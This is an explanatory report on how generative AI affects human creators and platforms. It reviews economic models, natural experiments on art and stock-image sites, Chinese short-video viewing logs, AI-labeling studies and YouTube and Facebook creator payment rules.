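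The amount of human work a platform needs can be tiny. Suppose it needs 100 units of content in a single subject, and that x units of human work allow the AI to generate 10√x more. It then needs about 38 units from people. If the AI can generate 50√x, it needs fewer than 4, and at 100√x it needs about 1. With the square root, the platform always needs some human work, because the first bit is enormously productive, but under the theorem it can still replace 99% of its creators' output. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) describes a model in which human creation on every topic eventually stops, though it also raises the possibility that AI output would then get worse and revive demand for human work.

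Whether output would get worse depends on how training on the output of earlier models affects a model. Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2023 work Chaimanowong cites, called the resulting loss of quality "model collapse." The effect seems to depend on how much of the training data is generated. Yao and colleagues summarize a 2023 study by Bertrand and colleagues as finding that a small amount of generated data can improve a model, while too much, for instance more than half, leads to collapse.

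Chaimanowong's 2026 simulation adds a market to the experiment. Each post is a number, and most viewers want posts near −2 or +2. Over ten rounds, creators choose between handmade and generated posts, and each round's AI learns from the previous round's posts. Without a bonus, the AI starts out well trained but drifts until most posts are near 0, which very few viewers want. By the tenth round the platform earns 0.705 per viewer, compared with 0.9 for a perfect match. The best bonus tried raises the platform's total profit over the ten rounds by 8%, although the platform keeps 90% of revenue in this simulation.

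The AI in this simulation retains only data from the latest round, whereas a real platform could store its old data or keep using its old model. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the effects of careless retraining than about the effects of creators leaving.

The same objection applies to the image shop, where the unpaid creators were protected only by their ability to take their data with them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a creator's threat to leave is weaker if the shop keeps permanent rights to her past work. They don't calculate the effect, but under their formulas the generator in the example above would still be worth 0.50 to every buyer after both creators had left. The shop could price the creators out, sell everyone a generated picture and earn 0.50 per buyer instead of 0.36, leaving no gain for creators or buyers.

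A strong base model weakens the constraint in a different way. In the shop model, a buyer can use a general-purpose generator elsewhere, so the shop's generator is worth paying for only if the creators' work makes it better. A feed's generator has less need to beat the alternatives, because the audience is already there and only has to keep watching.

The number of creators also matters. With two creators, losing either one ruins the generator. A video site has millions, and although it may need them as a group, any one of them can leave without noticeably harming its AI, so the site has no reason to protect that creator's sales in particular. Polluted data may also harm someone other than the site, as it does when creators use tools from outside AI companies that train on many platforms at once.

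Luo and colleagues consider their assumption most relevant where licenses need renewing or creators keep producing new work. An archived stock photograph of an office stays useful for years, but an archive contains nothing about this week's match or a dance that began yesterday. In the model of Ai and colleagues, both the platform's earnings and total welfare are lower when the platform buys data through a broker instead of directly from creators, because creators learn from large public contracts how much their work is worth to buyers.

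### From image shops to feeds

| Model | How the platform earns money | What the AI needs from creators | What happens to human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sells pictures | Both creators' current work | Both sell if data is unpaid; the weaker sells nothing if it is paid |
| Keinan and Ben-Porat | Attention to generated content | Whatever creators share | Continues, at a lower level if the AI is strong |
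| Yao and colleagues | Left out of the model | All human output | A few efficient creators remain |
| Ai and colleagues | Meets demand at the lowest cost | Some work in every subject | Shrinks but never reaches zero |
| Chaimanowong | Share of revenue from likes | Nothing in the basic model | Can disappear |
| Wu and colleagues | Share of revenue from engagement | Nothing | Disappears if the AI is good enough |

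Human work survives in the four models where the AI needs current human work, but it can disappear in the two where the AI doesn't. These results largely depend on what each model assumes about the AI, so they can't show whether a platform could do without people. Two of the four models where human work survives also assume that human work alone draws the audience.

The shop model differs most from a feed, because its buyers pay a price for each picture. A free video site can't make a creator's work more expensive, but its recommender can show it less often. The model's basic mechanism still applies, because a site that depends on small creators and doesn't pay them for their data has to leave them enough views to make staying worthwhile. Viewers of a free site would lose out through more advertising or less suitable videos instead of higher prices. The gain from a perfect match is also doubtful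 for a feed, because it depends on buyers describing the picture they want, which people scrolling don't do.

A creator on a feed may also want an audience more than a payment. Srinivasan's Reddit posters worked for upvotes, and many video creators earn money from sponsors who pay for reach. A payment for data would not replace upvotes or sponsorship income, so a site that paid for data but took away views might lose these creators, whereas the shop would keep them.

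The most important difference is the effect of paying for data. In the shop, it increases displacement because buyers value a generated picture more than one by the weaker creator. On a video site where viewers like generated clips somewhat less, the same rule could reduce displacement. If the site had to pay out 45% of the revenue from generated clips, as it does for human-made ones, it would lose the saving in the break-even rule and would profit from replacing a human clip only if the generated one earned more per view.

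## Natural experiments on art and image platforms

The models above rest on assumptions about how creators respond to generated content. Researchers can observe the actual response on art sites. Image generators good enough to compete with illustrators appeared within a few months of each other in 2022, and the sites reacted differently. Pixiv labeled generated pictures, DeviantArt and Lofter added their own generators, Graffiti Kingdom banned generated art, and a large stock-image marketplace let sellers offer it.

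Economists call events like these natural experiments, because they affect some people more than others without any researcher arranging it. Economists usually analyze them with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose illustrators upload 15% fewer pictures after a generator appears, while comic artists, whose work it can't yet imitate, upload 5% fewer. The 5% presumably reflects things that affected everyone, such as the time of year, so economists attribute the other 10 percentage points to the generator.

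This method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand, but not whether they would have stayed parallel. The method also measures only the gap between the groups, so the estimate is too small if the generator hurts comic artists too, and too large if viewers tired of generated illustrations turn to comics.

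| Platform | Event | Who acted | Exposed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | NovelAI's image generator, October 2022 | An outside firm | Illustrators | Comic artists |
| DeviantArt | DreamUp generator, November 2022 | The platform | Digital artists | Craft artists |
| Graffiti Kingdom | Ban on generated art, February 2023 | The platform | All creators | Earlier joiners, before the ban |
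| Lofter | Profile-picture generator, March 2023 | The platform | All creators | Earlier joiners, before the launch |
| Stock-image marketplace | Permission to sell labeled generated images, announced December 2022 | The platform | Ordinary subjects | Brands, where the ban on generated images remained |

The Pixiv study measures how generated art affects a site's creators, because an outside generator arrives regardless of what the platform decides. The other four events are tests of how a platform's own decision affects creators.

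### Pixiv and an outside generator

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. It earns money from advertising, premium subscriptions and a 10% commission on what creators sell to fans through its services. On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI service, which drew well in this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated. The share was only 4% for new comics because the model couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

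Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this gap to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends until then. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, or by 11.3% when counting only human-made posts.

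Fewer than 0.5% of these established creators switched to making most of their posts with AI, though the figure excludes anyone who used AI only for sketches. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of the generated pictures. Newcomers who relied on AI posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. The new competition therefore came almost entirely from newcomers, not from established artists working faster.

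The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, the largest drop of any group, while the less active half uploaded about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also point out that studies of successful artists alone will exaggerate the average effect.

Commercial illustrators, who mostly linked their posts to sites where they sell work, cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators. But the 14.3% is relative to commercial comic artists, who increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists over the same months. Measured against those other comic artists, commercial illustrators cut their uploads by only about 4%. The larger figure is evidence that money made artists more sensitive to AI only if commercial illustrators would otherwise have had the same increase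 as commercial comic artists.

Attention fell much more than uploads did. Pixiv users can save a picture by bookmarking it, and the site records the date of each bookmark. After the launch, new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Bookmarks matter to artists because they turn attention into paid subscriptions and commissions, and because attention can be a reward in itself, as on Reddit.

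Kim and colleagues also looked for direct competition by dividing the pictures into 58 categories, mostly franchises such as Pokémon or Genshin Impact. For each category, they divided the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. This ratio ranged from about zero to 0.6. They estimated that a ratio 0.1 higher was associated with a further drop of about 11% in bookmarks per illustration and about 1.5% in uploads by illustrators who mainly drew that franchise, though the evidence for the drop in uploads is weak (p = 0.075).

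Bookmarks fell most in the franchises where generated pictures were most common. Fear alone would not explain this pattern, because artists in every franchise had presumably heard the same alarming news about AI. The most exposed artists also adapted by reducing their use of the tags most common on generated pictures from about 20% to 18% and drawing for slightly more franchises.

Generated illustrations received only 16% fewer bookmarks than human-made ones in the first three months after upload, about 63 a month each compared with 75. If views fell by the same proportion, d, the loss from viewers' dislike in the break-even rule above, would be 0.16, far below the 0.45 share that YouTube pays on short videos. But bookmarks don't measure views directly, and the comparison does not adjust for who made the picture or what it showed.

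The study ends in March 2023 because Pixiv soon afterward restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter generated work. It would be hard to repeat today because newer generators can keep a character consistent across many pictures. Comic artists have therefore probably lost some of the protection that made them a suitable comparison group in 2022.

An outside generator doesn't always hurt established artists. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines a Chinese art commission site after an image model leaked online. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and established artists kept most of the market. One likely reason for the difference from Pixiv is that artists who sell commissions can use the generator to fill more orders at lower prices, while artists on Pixiv compete with other people's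 generated pictures for viewers' time.

### DeviantArt and its own generator

DeviantArt is one of the oldest and largest art sites, where artists show their work, sell downloads and take commissions. On November 11, 2022, it launched an image generator called DreamUp and made its artists' work available as training data by default. After protests, it reversed the default within two days.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewelry and dolls by hand. The site had featured work by all of them before 2021, and none of them used AI. By Lin's main estimate, digital artists published 21% fewer works relative to craft artists over the following 14 months. Her other estimates range from 10% to 19%, and the 12% estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data exclude artists who deleted their accounts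 before Lin collected it, so the estimates probably understate the fall.

The 21% fall is about twice the effect on Pixiv, but the difference may be partly because it describes featured artists. The most prolific artists on Pixiv also cut back more than average. Some of the fall might have happened without DreamUp, because Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, had come out in August and NovelAI's generator in October.

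Lin's best evidence comes from 1,467 of the artists who also posted on Instagram. Among them, digital artists published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6% fewer on Instagram, and the 6% drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A general loss of motivation or customers should have reduced their posts on both sites. They seem instead to have kept making art but posted less of it on DeviantArt. This is closer to partial exit than to displacement, and it is the clearest sign in any of these studies that creators punish a platform for its own choice. However, the sample is small, and the 24% drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The launch also combined the generator with the training default, so it is unclear which of them the artists objected to.

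Lin found no clear loss of attention on DeviantArt, unlike on Pixiv. Her main estimate is that favorites, the nearest equivalent to Pixiv's bookmarks, fell 6% per work. The margin of error extends to a fall of about 21%, which is still smaller than the drop on Pixiv. An alternative estimate that gives more weight to very popular works shows a 22% fall, but Lin discounts it because she attributes it to a small number of star pieces. A site that depends on traffic might not discount it, because star pieces bring in a large share of its traffic. In slides from January 2025, Lin concludes that anger or fear of future competition is a more likely cause of the withdrawal than lost attention.

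About 11% of the featured artists in Lin's data used AI, far more than on Pixiv, but she counted anyone who had posted even one work tagged as AI. Established artists who used it published 55% to 60% more than before. The number of newcomers barely changed. Those who used AI published far more than earlier newcomers had, and their works received fewer downloads on average.

### Lofter, Graffiti Kingdom and the meaning of a launch

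Lofter is a Chinese site for art, writing, photography and fan works. On March 6, 2023, it launched a tool that generated profile pictures from text prompts, and said it had not trained the tool on users' work. Creators protested. The next day Lofter limited the tool to profile pictures that users could not download or publish, and on March 8 it removed the tool. It apologized twice over the following week. Two weeks before the launch, another Chinese art site, Graffiti Kingdom, had banned generated art and announced it would review existing uploads.

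Each of these decisions affected everyone on the site at once, which left no unexposed group. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) therefore compares creators with people who had joined a few months earlier, at the same stage of membership. For example, it compares creators who had joined Lofter 12 months before the launch with people who had joined 15 to 19 months before it. The earlier group had reached that stage before the launch.

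An online appendix, *Platform AI Policies*, contains the monthly estimates. Lofter creators' output was about 9% lower than the comparison group's in the first month, 11% lower in the second and still 7% lower in the sixth. In another version, which covers three months and uses slightly different comparison groups, the fall is about 16% in both the second and third months. On Graffiti Kingdom, output rose by 2% to 3% in each of the six months after the ban.

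The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. All of these figures are based on the logarithm of the number of works plus one, a common way to include months in which a creator posts nothing, which is most months for most creators. When the researchers estimated the percentage change in the number of works directly, the fall on Lofter was 23% in the first month and about 45% in the second and third. The rise on Graffiti Kingdom was 19% in the first month and 13% in the second, and was gone by the third. How long that rise lasted is also uncertain. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), which summarizes a talk by Fu, gives its length as about two months, while the appendix shows it lasting six.

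The fall on Lofter lasted at least six months, although the tool was available for only two days and its pictures can't have taken much of anyone's audience. Huang and colleagues conclude that creators were responding to what the launch implied about the site's plans and how much it valued them. Creators' posts support this. According to the Marketing Science Institute, only 7% of the complaints were about the tool itself. The others were about being replaced, the quality of generated art and copyright.

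Popular creators, creators who also posted on other sites, and creators who disliked AI cut back the most. Losing popular creators does the most damage under the condition derived earlier for substitution to be profitable.

Unlike the Pixiv study, this design uses a comparison group whose months all fall before the launch. Anything else that discouraged artists in the spring of 2023, such as better generators from other companies, would therefore be counted as an effect of Lofter's tool. The simultaneous rise on Graffiti Kingdom is some evidence against a general slump, but a few of the artists behind that rise may have been leaving Lofter. In that case, the two results would partly reflect the same artists switching platforms.

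Both results concern uploads, but advertisers pay for viewing, so Lofter may have lost very little if few people would have looked at the missing works. The study also does not show what happens when a platform keeps its generator despite protests, as DeviantArt did. Lofter's creators may have stayed away because its removal of the tool did not convince them, or they may have come back sooner than they would have if the tool had remained.

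### A marketplace that let generated images in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a stock-image marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos, which businesses, bloggers and journalists use through monthly subscriptions. In December 2022 it announced that sellers could offer generated images if they labeled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. The marketplace kept banning generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns.

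Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms. They used the 395 brand names among those terms, such as Starbucks, as the comparison group for ordinary terms such as "tennis ball." This marketplace is a tolerant platform of the kind described at the start, since outside sellers made the generated images and the site paid them the same 33% share as other sellers.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates of what happened under the ordinary terms, relative to the brand names.

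| | Human-made images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | −15% | +136% |
| Active sellers | −29% | +47% |
| Sales | −28% | +82% |

The 2025 version of the study estimated that total sales rose by 39% and new images by 78%. The estimates changed between versions, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes. By the newer figures, 182 images sold with the policy for every 100 that would have sold without it, and about 110 of the 182 were generated.

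As on Lofter, the announcement alone led some human contributors to leave, before they had much generated competition. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy, the number of active human sellers fell by about 16% and the number of new images they added fell by about 14%.

Goldberg and Lam see the sales growth as a net benefit to the platform, but they observed image sales, not subscriptions. In their example, a buyer pays $30 a month for up to ten images, and the marketplace pays the seller about $1 for each one used. If generated images lead that buyer to use eight a month instead of six, the marketplace pays out about $2 more and collects nothing extra. It gains only if the wider choice brings in new subscribers or leads existing ones to buy larger plans. The sales measure also covers only newly published images, so a generated image bought in place of an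 old photograph appears as growth.

The design can't fully separate the effects of the marketplace's decision and the spread of outside generators. A blogger who needs a picture of a tennis ball can make one with another company's tool, but a journalist who needs a photo of a real Starbucks can't. Human-made images of ordinary subjects would therefore have lost some sales even if the marketplace had kept its ban everywhere.

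In the 2025 estimates, the number of new human-made images fell by about 17% in subjects that mostly show people, compared with 23% in other subjects. A picture of a recognizable person needs that person's signed release, which is awkward to obtain for a generated face, so the rule may have given photographers some protection.

Generated images almost entirely replaced human work on small, specialized subjects. The break-even rule suggested the opposite because it assumed that the site pays for generation. Here the sellers pay, and a seller who can make hundreds of pictures for very little money has no reason to avoid a subject that sells only a few a month. A platform that lets others upload generated content may therefore lose its specialist creators sooner than one that generates its own.

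Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model that predicts, from the picture alone, whether it would have sold before AI arrived. By this measure, the remaining human work improved slightly. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that the weaker artists were probably the ones who left. But the measure favors pictures that resemble what used to sell, so it would miss the loss of an unusual photographer whose work had few buyers. The 2025 version of the study found that generated images made the selection more varied, while the 2026 version found that they cluster around similar kinds of picture and that human sellers have moved toward kinds that AI supplies less.

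The 28% fall in human sales can't be used directly to estimate how many views a platform loses when creators leave, because it combines buyers who switched to generated images with sellers who stopped uploading. Human sales and the number of human sellers fell by almost the same proportion, so a rough calculation from the table suggests that the average remaining seller sold about as many images as before but uploaded about 20% more. The 2025 study's data end in 2024, too early to show how many sellers would keep uploading more for the same sales, or how they would compete with the much better generators released since.

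## What viewing records show about generated video

A video site that sells advertising earns its money from the time people spend watching. Viewing time is therefore better evidence about d, the loss from viewers' dislike in the break-even rule, than the bookmarks and sales that art sites record. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, analyzed viewing logs from a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. They don't name the platform, but four of the ten authors work for Kuaishou, and they cite Kuaishou's financial results as the source for the platform's spending on AI.

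The logs come from the platform's Local Life channel, which covers restaurants, shops and other local services. In early 2024 the platform gave creators in the channel a tool for generating videos. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of active creators used it, and generated videos made up about 30% of uploads.

### How the study paired creators and viewings

Directly comparing creators who use AI with creators who don't would be misleading, because the two groups differed from the start. Those who adopted the tool had uploaded an average of 20 videos in the preceding two weeks, four times as many as the others.

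Shi and colleagues therefore used matching, which pairs each member of one group with the most similar member of the other. They started with 10,763 creators who first used the tool in the second half of March 2025 and posted at least one generated video in April or May. For each one, they looked for creators in the same subject category, city and brand tier who had never used the tool, and chose the one closest in followers and in recent uploads, plays and watch time. They first put these measures on a common scale so that play counts, which run into the thousands, wouldn't outweigh the rest. This produced 2,497 pairs, and they built three more sets of pairs in the same way.

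| What the researchers paired | Pairs | Had to be identical | Had to be as close as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creator who adopted the tool and one who didn't | 2,497 | Subject category, city, brand tier | Followers; recent uploads, plays and watch time |
| A viewing of a generated video and a viewing of a human-made one | 47,288 | Viewer's gender, age group and city; creator's category and city; upload date; time of day | Viewer's recent watching of each kind of video; creator's followers and recent record |
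| A generated video and a human-made one | 178,854 | Creator's category and city; upload date | Creator's followers and recent record |
| A viewer under one recommender and a viewer under another | 4,735 | Gender, age group, city | Recent watching of each kind of video |

### More videos, less attention for each

In April and May, creators with the tool typically posted about four more videos than their matches. The difference was about 74% in a regression on logarithms. Generated videos accounted for the increase. These creators made fewer videos by hand than their matches, so the tool replaced some of their own work.

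The AI users' total engagement was nearly the same as that of the creators they were matched with. The main measure was the valid view, which lasts at least seven seconds, or to the end if the video is shorter. Because AI users posted more videos, each one drew roughly 40% fewer valid views on average. The generated videos probably drew even fewer, because the videos these creators still made by hand supplied a substantial part of their views. Creators could accept fewer views per video because a generated video takes so little effort.

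The paired viewings measure the audience's preference more directly. The share of viewings that counted as valid was 7.6 percentage points lower for generated videos, and the share that ran to the end was 2.7 points lower. These gaps are large in relative terms because people swipe past most videos within seconds. Estimated from the paper's regression statistics, roughly 12% of viewings of human-made videos were valid, compared with 5% for generated ones, and about 4% and 1.5% ran to the end. By that estimate, a generated video was about 60% less likely to get a valid view or to be watched to the end. The paper's daily index of viewers' preference also favors human-made video, with generated video scoring 0.30 to 0.40 relative to it.

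The loss in watch time was smaller. Viewers spent 2.2 seconds less on a generated video on average, but only 0.2 seconds less in the typical pair, presumably because in most pairs both viewers swiped away almost at once. The creators in this sample had held viewers for about six seconds per play over the previous two weeks, so 2.2 seconds is about a third of that.

A feed that places ads between videos earns money more from viewing time than from valid views, so a third is probably the better estimate of d. At d = 0.30, the $1 clip in the earlier table needs 3,330 views to recover its cost. At d = 0.60, it never recovers its cost because d is larger than the creator's share.

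### How the recommender responded

The recommender showed generated videos to fewer people. Over the 31 days after upload, a generated video typically got 59 fewer showings than the video it was matched with and reached 90% of its total showings two days sooner. The regression on logarithms, which gives more weight to proportional differences, suggests generated videos got about a sixth as many showings as their matches.

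A recommender trained on engagement could produce this result without any information about who or what made a video. If the first people to see a video swipe past it, its predicted engagement falls, and the recommender shows it to fewer others. The paper doesn't say whether the platform also had a rule for demoting generated videos.

The researchers then used daily records of about 118 million videos over a year to study how exposure changed as generated uploads grew. They ran a Granger test, which checks whether past changes in one quantity help predict later changes in another. Increases in generated uploads predicted a fall in the exposure of new generated videos (p = 0.022). Human-made uploads showed no such pattern. With every additional 10,000 generated uploads a day, the share of new generated videos that reached ten people or fewer rose by about 1.4 percentage points.

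Views per video fall as uploads rise, partly because more videos share a limited amount of viewing. But when human-made uploads rose 10%, total views of human-made videos rose 5% to 7%. When generated uploads rose 10%, total views of generated videos rose only 1% to 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Additional generated videos therefore mostly took views from other generated videos. A single creator could make up for weak videos by posting more of them, but creators of generated videos as a group gained almost no views.

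The average valid-view rate across all new videos stayed about the same as generated uploads grew. Doubling the generated supply would change the rate by between −2% and +6%, a fairly narrow margin of error. Shi and colleagues conclude that the recommender protected viewers from the influx. However, the rate only covers people who are watching, so it would not show whether people had begun to open the app less often.

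The platform also ran two kinds of recommender, one driven by the reactions of the whole audience and the other by each viewer's own. Among matched viewers, generated videos took up about two percentage points more of the feed under the individual version. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but there are two plausible reasons. First, if 80 of 100 viewers skip generated clips and 20 enjoy them, a recommender that scores clips by everyone's reactions will rank them low for all 100, while one that follows individual reactions will keep showing them to the 20. Second, the individual version learns from much less data, so it may take longer to detect that someone dislikes generated clips and show her more of them in the meantime. The study can't establish whether the extra clips went to people who wanted them or were shown by mistake.

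### Reasons for caution

Matching can only account for what the platform recorded. For example, it would miss that a restaurant owner took up the tool because she already planned to post more for a spring promotion. Shi and colleagues calculated that, to cancel the difference in output, a hidden factor like this would have to explain about 26% of the remaining variation in both adoption and output. The strongest factor they measured explained about 5% for adoption and 2% for output, so the finding that AI users posted more is hard to overturn. Their finding of about equal total engagement is much less certain, and one version of the estimate puts AI users about 14% behind on completed views.

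Matching also left out most of the heaviest users. The matched adopters had uploaded about 7 videos in the previous two weeks, compared with 20 for all adopters. The matched viewers had watched about 14 minutes of human-made video in that time, compared with an average of six to eight hours in the full sample. The results therefore describe small creators and light viewers best.

The videos were not matched on length. Generated videos averaged 21 seconds and human-made ones 41, which may explain part of the gap in watch time. The difference in length can't explain the gap in completed views, because shorter videos should be easier to finish.

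The study counted a video as generated if the platform's own tool had made it. To check for videos made with other AI tools, the researchers ran a commercial detector, Sightengine, on a small sample. It flagged 69% of the videos labeled as generated and 24% of the others. Some of the 24% may be false positives, but any generated videos in the human-made group would make the measured gap too small.

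The human-made videos also set a low standard. The creators behind the matched viewings had each uploaded an average of about 480 videos in two weeks, or 34 a day, which suggests businesses posting in bulk. Viewers might lose far more if generated clips replaced someone they followed. But the logs cover one tool in one channel and end in May 2025, and generators have improved a great deal since then.

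Kuaishou, which also makes generated advertising, stands to benefit from the conclusion that its recommender keeps the feed healthy. It has less to gain from the finding that viewers skip the videos its tool makes, so that finding is more credible.

### The content or the label

The logs don't record why people swiped away. Viewers may have found the videos dull, or recognized them as AI-made and objected to that. Most of them probably saw no mandatory label, because China's requirement for explicit labels on generated content took effect on September 1, 2025, three months after the logs end (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

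But viewers can also guess whether a video is generated. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly identified generated videos 60% of the time, and 53% of the time when the video came from a commercial provider's closed model. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports on 11,123 people who judged 50 unlabeled pictures, about half of them generated. People tended to believe that their favorite was human-made, whether it was or not. Suspecting AI may cause people to dislike a picture or result from disliking it. Some of the gap on the Chinese platform could therefore come from suspicion, even without a label.

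Experiments can separate the two causes by showing people the same material under different labels. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments that did this with Instagram profiles and nearly 700 people. The labels described the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. According to the business school's own account of the study (Sørensen, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*), with emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower under the AI-generated label and 24 points lower under the AI-enhanced one. With informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

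These people were in an experiment about labeled posts and reported their own reactions. The effect is much smaller in a real feed. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) examined engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced a disclosure policy, and also reported eight experiments. According to Science Says, a newsletter that summarizes marketing research, the TikTok data covered 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, and labeled posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes.

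Carney and colleagues found that the label weakened people's sense of connection to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. It did not work by making them doubt the post's quality. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill. This suggests that a label would do little harm to a video about a restaurant's lunch menu but more to a personal diary.

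Advertising research gives some idea of how generated content and its label separately affect viewers. Mobilocard's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University in which generated picture ads drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Disclosing that AI had made the ads reduced clicks by 31.5%.

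Video ads seem to work differently. According to App Developer Magazine, the polling company Ipsos and Syracuse University tested 20 ads on 3,000 American consumers, and the human-made ads scored 14% higher on short-term effectiveness and 17% higher on long-term effectiveness. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* describes a trial with 900 Americans in which labeling generated video ads did no measurable harm. But MediaScience, which ran the trial, has its own AI video business.

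The evidence on text is more favorable to AI. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), Wu, Ng and colleagues scored almost a million LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing, which the posters had mostly not disclosed. A person's posts received slightly more reactions and comments when they showed more signs of AI writing. Nearly all of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for features such as length and links, so AI's advantage seems to have been that it wrote longer posts with fewer links.

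The discount on the Chinese platform therefore probably comes mainly from the content. It appeared before labels became compulsory, and it is several times larger than the label's effect on TikTok, although valid views and likes are different measures. Better generators could shrink the discount, and the picture ads suggest that it can disappear. But a label reduces engagement even when the content is identical, so better generators would not remove that part.

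How much a platform loses to labels depends on whether viewers notice them. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers behind the Instagram experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms make their labels easy to overlook, and cited Meta figures showing that only about 0.006% of users engaged with the labels. But European Union transparency requirements for some AI-made content took effect in August 2026, and YouTube announced in May that it would place labels directly on its short videos. If a visible label cut watching by 7%, as it cut likes on TikTok, d would rise from 0.30 to about 0.35, and the $1 clip would need about 4,950 views instead of 3,330 to pay for itself.

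## Creator payments and content farms on video platforms

Uploaders on the Chinese platform could benefit from posting generated clips even if viewers skipped most of them. Content farms make a business of this by publishing in bulk, as cheaply as possible, to collect advertising or bonus payments. Whether they profit depends on what the platform measures and who qualifies for payment.

### What platforms pay for

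YouTube can tell which ads ran with a long video, so it pays the creator 55% of the revenue from those ads. Fans can also pay a creator through memberships or tips, and YouTube passes on 70% of those payments. Shorts, its videos of up to three minutes, need another payment method because their ads run between videos in a feed.

Each month YouTube divides the ad revenue from the Shorts feed among the videos according to engaged views, after removing bot traffic and unedited copies of other people's clips. If a Short uses one song, half of its revenue goes toward music licensing, and if it uses two, two thirds does. The rest goes into a Creator Pool. YouTube allocates the pool to creators in proportion to their views in each country, and each creator keeps 45% of their allocation.

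In YouTube's own hypothetical example, the Shorts in one country draw 100 million views and £100,000 in advertising, and a fifth of them use one song. Music licensing takes £10,000, leaving a pool of £90,000. A creator with a million views is allocated £900 and keeps £405. All the creators together receive £40,500, and YouTube keeps £49,500. The company therefore parts with about 50% of the revenue and not 45%. If it replaced those Shorts with generated clips that used no licensed songs, it would save the music money too. (Songs from Dream Track, YouTube's own music generator, count as licensed music here.)

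Creators get less of each subscription dollar. In August 2026 YouTube said it puts 30% of net revenue from its Premium subscription, and 60% from the more limited Premium Lite, into a pool. Creators of long videos get 55% of their allocation from the pool, or 16.5 cents of each dollar of net Premium revenue. The rest covers running costs, promotion and payments to music companies.

Many YouTube channels get no share of ad revenue. YouTube currently shares it only with channels that have 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. On February 1, 2027, it will double both viewing requirements for new applicants. It will also stop sharing Shorts revenue with any channel with fewer than 10 million Shorts views in the last 90 days. At the rate in YouTube's example, a channel just below that threshold would lose about £1,350 a month. Revenue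 from Shorts whose creators don't qualify goes toward music licensing or stays with YouTube.

Facebook's Content Monetization program, which creators join by invitation, pays for photos and text as well as Reels (its short videos) and Stories. According to Facebook (2026), earnings depend on qualified views, watch time and engagement.

| Program | What it pays for | What creators get |
|---|---|---|
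| YouTube, long videos | Ads on the video | 55% of net revenue |
| YouTube Shorts | Share of engaged views in a country | 45% of their allocation from the pool |
| YouTube Premium | Subscribers' watch time and views | 55% (long videos) or 45% (Shorts) of their allocation from a pool of 30% of net revenue |
| Facebook Content Monetization | Qualified views, watch time, engagement | A payment based on performance |
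| Instagram Features (videos of up to 90 minutes) | Nothing from ads so far | Individual deals for a few creators |

YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion from 2022 to 2025, an average of about $25 billion a year. The total doesn't show whether payments are growing. PPC Land's *YouTube gains 50,000 US jobs to hit 540,000 in 2025 report* notes that YouTube first announced the $100 billion in September 2025, before the four years ended, and in April 2026 described it as covering the period since 2021.

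Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Reels earned 60% of that, and the other 40%, more than $1 billion, went to Stories, photos and text posts. Photos and text are even cheaper to generate than video.

### Why a farm can afford to fail

Suppose, as in the break-even rule, that a thousand views of a Short bring in $2, of which the creator gets $0.90. Suppose also that most of a farm's clips get almost no views, but occasionally one draws 100,000 and earns $90. If each clip costs the farm $0.50, it breaks even with one hit in 180 clips. At $0.05 a clip, one hit in 1,800 is enough. A person who puts $50 worth of work into each clip needs more than half of them to be hits.

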